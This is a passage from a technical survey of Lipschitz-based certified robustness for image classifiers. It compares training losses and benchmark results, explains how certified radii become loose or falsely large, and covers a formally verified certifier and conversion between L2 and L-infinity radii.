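R_soft = −(1/t) × log( Σ over i ≠ y of e^(−t × (f_y − f_i)/K_yi) ),

and add a decreasing function of R_soft to the cross-entropy loss. (Here a larger t makes the minimum sharper.) With ratios of 0.75 and 0.6 and t = 10, R_soft is 0.58, slightly below the true minimum of 0.6. The class with the smaller ratio gets 82% of the weight and the other gets 18%. The soft minimum never exceeds the true one and falls short of it by at most log(C − 1)/t. For the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, t = 10 would allow a shortfall of 0.53, more than the usual target radii, so t has to be larger there.

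Lai and colleagues' own loss, logit annealing, reduces the push on inputs that already have large margins. Let p be the softmax probability of the correct class after one subtracts an offset ξ from its logit and divides all the logits by a temperature T. The loss is

−T × (1 − p)^β × log p,

with T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5 in most of their experiments. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks quickly as p grows. With two classes, the push at a margin of 1 is 58% of the push at a margin of 0, much like the 54% of ordinary cross-entropy. At a margin of 2 it is down to 5%, compared with 24% for cross-entropy. The offset isn't tied to a target radius. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of 2 corresponds to a radius of 1.41, over three times the largest radius they test.

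They justify the loss with a theorem about capacity. A family of functions with low Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the family can fit random labels, can't reach large margins on all the training data if its error rate on new data is high. A small Lipschitz constant L limits this complexity, but the limit they derive, L times the average length of an input divided by the desired margin, is too loose to settle the matter. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so if their typical size is 0.5, its length is about 28. At that length, the theorem gives no useful bound for a margin of 1. Their better evidence is that training margins stayed below 2 even when they increased γ in certificate regularization.

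The losses differ in where they push:

| Loss | Wrong logits pushed down | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | the largest | those short of the target radius |
| Lipschitz-margin training | all, the highest most | all, less beyond the target |
| GloRo | all, with an extra push on the closest rival | all, less beyond the target |
| Offset and temperature | all, or only the largest if t is low | all, or only those short of the target if t is low |
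| EMMA | all, each with its own offset | all, with accuracy first for mislabeled ones |
| Certificate regularization (added term) | the largest | correctly labeled ones, all equally |
| Soft minimum (added term) | all, those with the smallest radius most | correctly labeled ones |
| Logit annealing | all, the highest most | mainly those with small or negative margins |

### Certified accuracy of current networks

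The table compares BRONet with LipNeXt, the 2026 network by Hu and colleagues. All accuracies are in percent, and the last three columns give certified robust accuracy at the stated L2 radius. "Generated" means the training set included extra images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
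| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | original | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | original | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | original | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | original | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64M | original | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | original | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
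| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | original | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | original | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | original | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | original | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1B | original | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2B | original | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |
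| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | with generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | with generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | with generated | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | with generated | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | with generated | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |

LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than BRONet models of similar size at every radius on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with the largest lead, about 3 points, on Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, LipNeXt needed two billion parameters to beat an 86-million-parameter BRONet by half a point in certified accuracy, although its clean accuracy was almost 5 points higher. That BRONet had also trained on two million generated images.

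These radii are small compared with the 0.5 to 3 that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet with randomized smoothing. At a radius of 1, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy, which is still a large advance for Lipschitz certificates over the 14.2% of an earlier network with 51 million parameters.

### Ordinary against certified accuracy

The ImageNet results at a radius of 1 come from separately trained networks. Hu and colleagues set the maximum training radius of LipNeXt to 1.5 times the radius they meant to test. The same two-billion-parameter architecture has an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1.

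Networks on CIFAR-10 show a similar tradeoff between clean accuracy and certified accuracy at large radii. Prach and Lampert's 2022 network classifies only 71.6% of the test images correctly, but it certifies 49.0% at radius 108/255, more than any other network in the table trained without generated images. The larger LipNeXt classifies 85.0% correctly and certifies 43.3% at that radius. The best network therefore depends on the radius, so a single column of such a table can be misleading.

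Certifying with a global Lipschitz constant need not cause this loss of accuracy. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier's local constants certify a finite set of inputs at radius ε, another classifier gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them with a global constant. This is possible because two certified inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, so one can draw the boundary halfway between the classes and use the signed distance to it as the score. They add that training may not find such a function.

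Hu and colleagues (2023) note that perfect certified accuracy is possible in principle on many standard datasets. They suggest that networks may lack the capacity to reach it, because smooth boundaries can require far more parameters. They also point to ImageNet's wrong labels and its photographs of several objects, for which no single label is right.

### Separating the loss from the architecture and the data

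New losses usually appear together with new architectures, so measuring a loss's contribution requires a controlled comparison. Each row of the next table gives the certified robust accuracy before and after a change. LiResNet, the architecture from the 2023 paper, adds each block's input to the output of a learned branch, as other residual networks do. It keeps that branch linear, which allows a tighter Lipschitz bound.

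| Change | Dataset | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy to logit annealing, 10-layer LipConvnet | CIFAR-10 | 62.1 → 63.4 | 29.2 → 32.6 |
| Cross-entropy to logit annealing, 10-layer LipConvnet | Tiny-ImageNet | 26.3 → 28.1 | 10.3 → 11.6 |
| GloRo (two-part variant) to EMMA, LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 66.2 → 66.3 | – |
| GloRo (two-part variant) to EMMA, LiResNet | Tiny-ImageNet | 28.8 → 30.3 | – |
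| Conventional residual network to LiResNet, 12 blocks, EMMA | CIFAR-10 | 60.0 → 66.3 | – |
| Generated images added, BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 70.6 → 78.3 | 42.5 → 54.5 |
| Generated images added, BRONet | ImageNet | 37.6 → 40.7 | 19.6 → 21.6 |

A better loss typically adds 1 or 2 percentage points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. EMMA makes almost no difference with ten classes but a clear difference with 200, which is consistent with the explanation for why it works. In an ordinary convolutional network, however, the gain was larger on CIFAR-100 (1.0 point) than on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet (0.8). Replacing certificate regularization with logit annealing added between 0 and 1.1 points at 36/255 across three kinds of orthogonal layer and three network widths.

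Lai and colleagues also measured the effect of each change between LiResNet and BRONet on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 35.3% to 36.6% with the logit annealing loss, then to 37.1% with a different pooling layer and to 37.6% with the new orthogonal convolutions. The loss accounts for more than half of the gain. On CIFAR-10, adding logit annealing to the larger BRONet raised certified accuracy by 0.4 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 0.5 points at 108/255.

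The annealing factor's own contribution is less clear. On CIFAR-100, raising β from 1 to 7 changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by only about 0.2 points and lowered it from 17.2% to 16.1% at 108/255. Lai and colleagues don't report a run with β = 0, which would remove the annealing but keep the offset and temperature.

LipNeXt trains with EMMA, and BRONet combines EMMA with logit annealing, so LipNeXt's lead over BRONet can't come from a newer loss. Size explains part of LipNeXt's results. In tests on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening a network of fixed width from 8 layers to 128 raised it from 22.4% to 26.8%, with no gain beyond 64 layers.

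On small datasets, larger networks eventually overfit. On CIFAR-10, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the 64-million-parameter version, but its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 is 2.6 percentage points lower. With generated images in the training data, going from 256 to 512 million parameters improved every measure on both CIFAR datasets.

On CIFAR-10, adding generated images had a larger effect than any other change, and it raised both ordinary and certified accuracy. With four million generated images, BRONet gained 5.6 points of ordinary accuracy, and its certified accuracy rose by 7.7 points at radius 36/255 and 12.0 points at 108/255. The runs with generated images also used larger batches and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so the images may not explain the whole gain. In the 2023 experiments, which used an older type of generator, certified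 accuracy at 36/255 rose by about 3 points on each of the three smaller datasets. Those generators were trained only on the original training images, so the gain doesn't come from outside data.

More images bring diminishing returns. Prach and Lampert (2025), cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If this means percentage points, the rate can't hold for generated images at BRONet's scale, because adding four million images to the original 50,000 is 6.3 doublings, which would predict a gain of more than 30 points.

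## Certified radii that are too small or false

A certified radius depends on a margin and a Lipschitz bound, and the bound can be too high or too low. If the bound exceeds the true Lipschitz constant, the radius is valid but smaller than necessary. If it is below the constant, the proof no longer holds, and the radius may cover inputs that the model labels differently. The formulas behind the certificates are conservative, so most measurements concern radii that are too small, but the programs that evaluate these formulas have also produced false radii.

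### How much distance a certificate loses

Tsuzuku and colleagues compare four distances for each image:

margin / computed bound ≤ margin / true global constant ≤ margin / local constant ≤ smallest adversarial perturbation.

The leftmost quantity is the certified radius, and the rightmost is the true distance to the decision boundary. From left to right, the steps remove the looseness of the computed bound, then the effect of steep places far from the image, then the assumption that the margin falls at the steepest local rate all the way to the boundary. (The local constant must cover a ball at least as large as the radius it certifies.)

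They estimated the ratio of neighboring distances for a small convolutional network, trained once in the ordinary way and once with their Lipschitz-margin training.

| Source of the loss | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound above the true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant above the local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Margin falling more slowly than the local constant allows | 1.82 | 1.15 |
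| Product of the three | 82 | 1.67 |

In the ordinary network, nearly all of the loss came from the layer-by-layer bound. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median distance an attack needed was 0.97. Even with a perfect local constant, the radius would have been 1.8 times smaller than the perturbation the attack found. Margin training reduced all three losses and raised the median certified radius to 1.02, so half of the images in the margin-trained network had a certified radius larger than the ordinary network's median attack distance of 0.97.

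The ratios are estimates because nobody can compute the two true constants for such a network. Tsuzuku and colleagues replaced each constant with the largest gradient they could find, which can't exceed the true constant. The true first ratio is therefore at most 39.9 for the ordinary network. The adversarial perturbations came from DeepFool, an attack that doesn't always find the shortest path across the boundary. The third ratio may therefore be too high, or it may be too low because the gradient search missed steeper gradients.

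The loss in certified radius was much larger for a 16-layer residual network trained with the same method on photographs of house numbers. Its median certified radius was about 0.029. An attack with perturbations of size 0.5, about 17 times that radius, still left 55% of the test images correctly classified.

### Upper and lower bounds on the same constant

Leino and colleagues measured how loose the Lipschitz bounds of their GloRo networks are by searching for pairs of inputs between which a logit difference changes as fast as possible. The fastest rate they found is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. They ran the search over the whole input space, starting from 100 random pairs of test images, and then again inside small balls around 100 test images.

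| Dataset | Computed upper bound | Fastest rate found anywhere | Average fastest rate near an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

For networks trained against the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the lower bound reaches 83% of the upper bound on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the upper bound was 54,000 and the lower bound was 140, or 0.3% of it. Training against the upper bound thus makes it far more accurate, as well as smaller.

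The decline from MNIST to Tiny-ImageNet may partly reflect a weaker search. Leino and colleagues point out that the steepest pair is harder to find with more input dimensions, so some of the looseness may be in the lower bound. They also spent less computation on estimating the constant when training on the larger datasets, which may have left those networks with looser upper bounds.

Replacing the upper bound with the lower bound would raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. The true Lipschitz constant can't be smaller than the lower bound, so a perfect global bound would add at most about six percentage points for this network. Attacks suggest that the room for improvement is larger, as the next table shows for the same family of networks.

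| Dataset and L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.7% | 97.8% | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 62.8% | 81.9% | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 58.4% | 69.2% | 10.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 22.4% | 32.3% | 9.9 |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two columns. On MNIST, the gap grows ninefold when the radius rises from 0.3 to 1.58. At 0.3, most images have a much larger margin than certification requires, so a loose bound has little effect.

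A more recent result at the small radius is similar. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) trained an MNIST network with eight hidden layers by the GloRo method. They certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, including images the network misclassified. Several attacks combined failed on 97.46% of the images, only 1.72 percentage points more.

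### What better local bounds gain

Xu and Sivaranjani tested their local bounds on an MNIST network with three hidden layers, trained with a gradient penalty but not for large certified radii. The product of the layer norms was 236, which gave a mean certified radius of 0.0020 over 20 sample images. The local bounds raised the mean to 0.0122, 6.14 times as large.

Most of this gain doesn't come from locality. For a ball of radius 0.5, the new method gave a bound of 59.96 for every one of the 20 images, so at that size it hardly depends on the image. Dividing 236 by 59.96 gives 3.9, the part of the improvement that comes from a better analysis of how the layers interact. Shrinking the balls accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.6. For the first image, the bound fell from 59.96 to 34.9 at a radius of 1/64, and to 6.1 at 1/256. But the certified radius can't exceed the ball's radius,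 so the very small bounds at 1/256 increased the radius of only one of the 20 images. (They tried only eight ball sizes, each half the previous one. A finer search would have raised some of the radii further.)

Even the improved radii look small compared with the results of an attack. Perturbations of size 0.5, about 40 times the mean certified radius, raised the network's test error only from just under 2% to 4.25%. A weak attack may explain some of the difference, but it would have to be very weak to explain a factor of 40.

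Local bounds make a much larger difference in deep networks not trained to be smooth. For a 30-layer network with random weights, the product of the layer norms was 3 × 10¹⁰. The best local bound was 85,000 for a ball of radius 0.2 and 0.009 for a ball of radius 0.04, while the gradient norm at the center was 0.0015. The bound probably drops so sharply because nearly all the neurons stay on one linear piece of their activation function inside the smaller ball.

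### Whether global constants limit certification

Leino and colleagues argue that a certificate based on one global constant can still compete with a local one. They base this on their Theorem 3, mentioned earlier, which shows that if local constants certify a finite set S of inputs at radius ε for a classifier f, a global constant can certify S at the same radius for another classifier g with the same labels on S.

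The proof for two classes constructs g from the inputs in S.

1. Two inputs in S with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the midpoint between them would lie within ε of both, and f would have to give it two labels.
2. Assign every point of the input space to the nearest member of S. This divides the space into cells, known as a Voronoi tessellation. The walls between cells with different labels form the decision boundary of g.
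3. Let g(x) be the distance from x to this boundary, divided by ε, with a positive sign on one side and a negative sign on the other. This is a signed distance function divided by ε, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/ε.
4. Any point b on the boundary is equally far from two inputs p and q in S that have different labels, and no member of S is closer. The distance from p to q is at most twice the distance from p to b. By step 1 it is more than 2ε, so b is more than ε away from p, and therefore from every member of S.
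5. Each input in S thus has a score of size greater than 1. Dividing it by 1/ε gives a certified radius greater than ε.

In one dimension, let f be −1 up to x = 1.4, rise with slope 10 to reach 1 at x = 1.6, and stay there. At x = 0, the global Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of only 1/10 = 0.1. The local constant is zero up to x = 1.4, so it certifies 1.4. The labels don't require f's steep rise. The function g(x) = x − 1.5 gives every input the same label as f, and its global constant of 1 certifies a radius of 1.5 at x = 0, which is the full distance to the decision boundary.

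With more than two classes, g assigns the class of the nearest input in S a score of d(x)/ε, where d(x) is the distance to the boundary, and assigns every other class zero. Each logit difference still has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε, so pairwise constants certify every input in S at radius ε. A joint constant would divide the certified radii by √2, which could leave some of these inputs uncertified at ε.

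The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but it doesn't show how to find one by training. Its g is a nearest-neighbor classifier that stores every input in S. The theorem doesn't guarantee that g is accurate on new images if S is the training set, and constructing g requires the test labels if S includes the test set. A network of practical size may also be unable to represent a boundary with so many pieces. In g, the steepest local rate is the same everywhere, whereas the GloRo networks' local rates averaged only 6% to 35% of their global bounds. Loose bounds account for some of that difference, but the difference still suggests that training falls well short of the ideal.

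Huster, Chiang and Chadha objected in 2018, in Leino and colleagues' summary, that even if the true global constant is small enough, the product of the layer norms may be too large to prove it. Huster and colleagues also found that penalizing weight norms in a two-layer network gave poor results on MNIST. Theorem 3 doesn't answer their objection, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge, because it concerns the true constant of g, not the constant a program would compute for a network.

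The absolute value function illustrates the problem. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer turns x into (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. The last layer adds two numbers, which also has a spectral norm of √2. The computed bound is the product of these norms, 2, so every certified radius is half as large as it should be. Brau and colleagues note that no plain stack of norm-constrained ReLU layers can represent this function, |x|, while preserving the gradient norm.

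The activation function MinMax, which sorts its inputs in pairs, removes the problem here. A network can compute |x| by mapping x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting the pair, and then subtracting the smaller number from the larger and dividing by √2. Each step has Lipschitz constant 1. Leino and colleagues used MinMax in their main experiments. It raised certified accuracy from 51.0% with ReLU to 58.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 15.6% to 22.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. According to Brau and colleagues, 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. This covers the function g for two classes, but the question is open for several outputs.

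In direct comparisons, GloRo networks with global bounds had higher certified accuracy than BCP, a training method from 2020 that uses local bounds. They reached 62.8% against 47.9% on MNIST at radius 1.58, 58.4% against 51.3% on CIFAR-10, and 22.4% against 20.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. They also certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while BCP took 5.8 seconds.

Part of the lead comes from the activation function, because the BCP networks used ReLU. With ReLU in both, the two methods are about equal on CIFAR-10 (51.0% and 51.3%), and BCP is ahead on Tiny-ImageNet (20.1% against 15.6%). Leino and colleagues write that their ReLU networks match or outperform BCP, but on Tiny-ImageNet they don't. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that global constants can compete when the architecture lets a program compute them accurately.

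### Estimates that approach the constant from below

A loose Lipschitz bound makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but an estimate below the true constant can invalidate the certificate. Such estimates most often come from power iteration, the usual way to compute a layer's spectral norm. For a weight matrix M, it starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, and takes ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ as its estimate. Each replacement turns v further toward the direction that M stretches most. The spectral norm is the largest value of this ratio over all nonzero vectors, so every estimate is exact or too small.

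*Gram iteration*, a method from 2023, approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the singular values. After n replacements, it computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and takes the square root n times. The estimates below are for a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. Power iteration starts from (1, 1).

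| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Gram iteration gives a valid bound at every step, but power iteration has no such guarantee and can seem to have converged when it hasn't. Suppose that a layer stretches one direction by 1 and 999 others by 0.95, and that the starting vector v has equal parts of all of them. Power iteration's estimate is 0.9501 after five steps and 0.9504 after ten, still 5% below the true value of 1. It takes about 50 steps to come within 0.2%. For the same matrix, Gram iteration gives 1.007 after six steps and 1.00001 after seven.

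Small errors multiply across layers. If the estimate is 2% too low in each of ten layers, the product is 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817 of its correct value. Dividing a margin by this product makes the radius 1/0.817 = 1.22 times as large. The larger radius may still be true, because the correct product is usually above the network's Lipschitz constant. In the CIFAR-10 network of Leino and colleagues, the upper bound was up to 44% above the true constant, enough to offset such an error. But the radius is no longer proven, and it would be false in a network whose product bound is nearly exact.

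A rough estimate is harmless during training if a valid bound replaces it before certification. Leino and colleagues ran a few steps of power iteration per update, then after training ran it until the estimate changed by less than 0.00001, but as the example shows, a small change doesn't guarantee a small error.

Tsuzuku and colleagues correct for this by proving a limit on the error that depends on how much the estimate changed in the last step, multiplied by the number of input dimensions. After ten steps in the example, adding this limit gives a valid upper bound of 1.16, which is 16% too high. The theorem guarantees the limit with a probability of only about 20% for one random start. About 30 independent starts would raise this to 99.9%, which still leaves a small chance of a false certificate. Calculating all the singular values directly avoids this uncertainty but takes more computation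 for large layers. An exactly orthogonal layer doesn't have this problem, because every vector gives the same ratio.

### Normalized inputs

A radius can also be false because the constant and the perturbation use different units. Image classifiers often subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. Only the division changes distances. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.1 in a pixel becomes a change of 0.4 at the first layer. A network with constant K for normalized inputs therefore has constant 4K for the original pixels.

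Leaving out this factor overstates every radius fourfold. A radius of 0.5 in normalized units is only 0.125 in pixel units, which is below the usual test radius of 36/255, or 0.141. When the color channels have different standard deviations, the reciprocal of the smallest one is a safe factor. Merging the normalization with the first layer and computing the spectral norm of the combined matrix gives a tighter bound.

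The same applies to batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network. After training, its scaling factors are fixed, so it is a linear layer with its own Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues include it in their bound and note that earlier work had ignored it. They found that in networks trained with a penalty on the weight matrices alone, the batch-normalization layers could cancel the penalty's effect.

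### Rounding errors

The proofs behind certificates assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, so the computed Lipschitz constant, margin and network outputs all contain errors. These errors are normally tiny compared with the margin, but a proof has to account for them.

The correction is simple if one has a limit on the rounding error. Suppose that every logit the computer produces is within e of its exact value, for all inputs. The exact logit difference at x may then be 2e smaller than the computed one. After a perturbation, rounding may lower the computed difference by another 2e. The certified radius becomes

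(computed margin − 4e) / K,

where K is a valid constant for the exact network. With a margin of 0.34, a constant of √2 and e = 0.00001, the radius shrinks by about 0.00003. The hard part is to prove a value of e that holds for a deep network and every input in the ball.

Rounding also affects networks that are 1-Lipschitz by design. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt saves computation by keeping its matrices orthogonal in reduced precision. Whether its Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic used in training as well as on the certification step. If rounding left each of 64 layers with a constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the product could reach 1.066, and radii computed with L = 1 would be up to 6.6% too large.

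### False certificates from a published program

Tobler and colleagues examined the program that Leino and colleagues had released with their paper and found three flaws that could produce false certificates.

- *Small weights.* The program's version of power iteration added a small number to avoid division by zero. In layers with very small weights, this number pushed the estimated constant well below the true one.
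- *Ties.* When all the logits were equal, the program certified the prediction at every radius. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero.
- *Rounding.* For extremely small weights, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero, which makes every certified radius infinite.

To demonstrate the flaw with small weights, they took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and rescaled two of its layers in opposite directions, which barely affects its true constants. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. The best honest result that Leino and colleagues had reported at this radius was 62.8%. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within the radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of them images that the program had certified. (Brau and colleagues describe the attacked share as larger than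 the certified one, but it is 86.8%.)

The demonstration required deliberately chosen weights, and the flaw involving ties requires a specially constructed input. For normally trained networks, the program's results were close to those of a verified certifier, as the measurements below show. The danger is greatest when a user downloads a network from a stranger and relies on the certifier to check it. Tobler and colleagues reported the two programming errors to the developers. They consider the program adequate for training, but not for certification where safety or security depends on it.

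### A verified certifier and its costs

They then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks mathematically whether a program meets its specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, then for any input that produces this output, all inputs within ε of it get the same label. The proof covers both the calculation of the Lipschitz bounds and the final comparison with the logits. It assumes a few standard facts about vectors and matrices, such as that the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm.

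The certifier uses Gram iteration for every layer except the last, where it uses the distances between weight rows. It calculates with exact fractions, but the matrices' entries would quickly become unmanageable, so each step rescales the matrix, truncates its entries to 16 decimal places, and adds a proven bound on the resulting error. The certifier computes square roots with Heron's method, which approaches the answer from above.

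The table gives results for three networks trained with the GloRo method. The figures in brackets are differences, in percentage points, from the original unverified program's results.

| Dataset | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% (−0.01) | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% (−0.03) | 20 minutes |
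| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% (−0.22) | 19 hours |

Verification therefore barely lowers a given network's certified accuracy. It requires substantial computing time, but only once per network. Certifying each output afterwards takes about 8 milliseconds on a laptop, regardless of the network's size.

The restriction on architecture reduces accuracy much more. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and the CIFAR-10 network of this kind labels just 57.7% of test images correctly. At the same radius, BRONet reaches a certified accuracy of 70.6% when trained without generated images, but no one has verified its certificates in this way. Tobler and colleagues expect that bias terms would be straightforward to add and that convolutional layers may be possible.

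Their proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. The certifier's arithmetic is exact, but the network rounds when it computes the logits. Accounting for this rounding would require a proven bound on the network's rounding error, the quantity e in the corrected radius.

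## Converting certificates between L2 and L-infinity

Nearly all the radii in the previous sections are L2 radii, because spectral norms bound how much a layer can stretch Euclidean distances. Much of the work on attacks instead uses the L-infinity norm and lets every pixel value change by up to 8 or 16 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) calls L-infinity the most standard setting for adversarial examples. A certificate in either norm implies one in the other, but the implied L-infinity radius can be hundreds of times smaller than the L2 radius it comes from.

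### The largest ball of one shape inside the other

For any perturbation δ with d coordinates,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞.

The first inequality holds because the square of the largest coordinate is one of the terms in the sum ‖δ‖₂². The second holds because each of the d terms is at most ‖δ‖∞². The first is an equality if δ changes a single coordinate, and the second if it changes all of them by the same amount.

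Suppose a classifier has a certified L2 radius r at x. If ‖δ‖∞ < r/√d, then ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d‖δ‖∞ < r, so the label stays the same. The L-infinity radius is therefore at least r/√d. Now suppose r is a certified L-infinity radius. If ‖δ‖₂ < r, then ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ < r, so r is also a valid L2 radius.

The L2 ball is round and the L-infinity ball is a cube. In d dimensions, the corners of a cube that extends t from its center along each axis lie √d × t from the center, so the largest cube inside an L2 ball of radius r extends r/√d. The largest L2 ball inside a cube that extends r has radius r, because it touches the centers of the cube's faces. Without more information about the classifier, neither implied radius can be larger, because the decision boundary may pass just outside a corner of the inner cube or the center of a face of the outer cube.

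Converting a radius to the other norm and back costs a factor of √d, whichever norm comes first. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 1 becomes an L-infinity radius of 0.018, and converting this back gives an L2 radius of 0.018. (An L2 radius is also a valid L1 radius, since ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁, while an L1 radius has to be divided by √d to give an L2 radius.)

### The cost for common image sizes

| Dataset | Values per image (d) | √d | L2 radius 36/255 as an L-infinity radius | L2 radius needed for L-infinity 8/255 |
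|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 1.29/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.65/255 | 1.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 110.9 | 0.32/255 | 3.48 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 | 0.09/255 | 12.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the common L2 test radius of 36/255 converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.65/255. Any two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255 apart in L-infinity, so the converted certificate covers no 8-bit image except the original. The L2 certificate also covers images that differ from the original by 35 steps of 1/255 in a single pixel value, or by one step in each of 1,295 pixel values.

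Using an L2 certificate to guarantee an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an L2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest of the usual test radii. A network certified at 1.74 would also keep its prediction if an attacker changed any three pixel values from 0 to 1, which a limit of 8/255 per value rules out. The L2 certificate therefore has to cover many perturbations that an L-infinity certificate does not.

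In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median L2 radius of 1.02 on MNIST. This converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.036, while a method aimed at L-infinity had certified 0.1. Converting that method's result to L2 guarantees a radius of only 0.1, about a tenth of Tsuzuku and colleagues' median. Each method certified a much larger radius in its own norm, so neither comparison shows which network was more robust overall.

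The growth of √d with image size partly reflects the growth of L2 distances between images. If two images are doubled in width and height by replacing each pixel with a 2×2 block of copies, the L2 distance between them doubles and the L-infinity distance stays the same. A fixed L2 radius of 36/255 is therefore a smaller change, relative to the differences between images, on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. If certified L2 radii grew in proportion to √d, the L-infinity radii converted from them would stay the same.

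### When the full cost is real

The factor √d is a worst case. For two classes with linear logits, let w be the gradient of the logit difference. The exact L2 radius is the margin divided by ‖w‖₂ and the exact L-infinity radius is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, so the L-infinity radius is smaller by a factor of

‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂.

In the earlier example with w = (3, −4, 12), the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 19/13, or about 1.46, while √3 is about 1.73. The exact L-infinity radius was 0.34, but dividing the L2 radius of 0.5 by √3 certifies only 0.29.

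The factor depends on how evenly the weights are spread over the coordinates:

| Gradient w | ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ | On CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate matters | 1 | 1 |
| 100 coordinates matter equally | √100 | 10 |
| Random Gaussian weights | about 0.8√d | 44 |
| All coordinates matter equally | √d | 55.4 |

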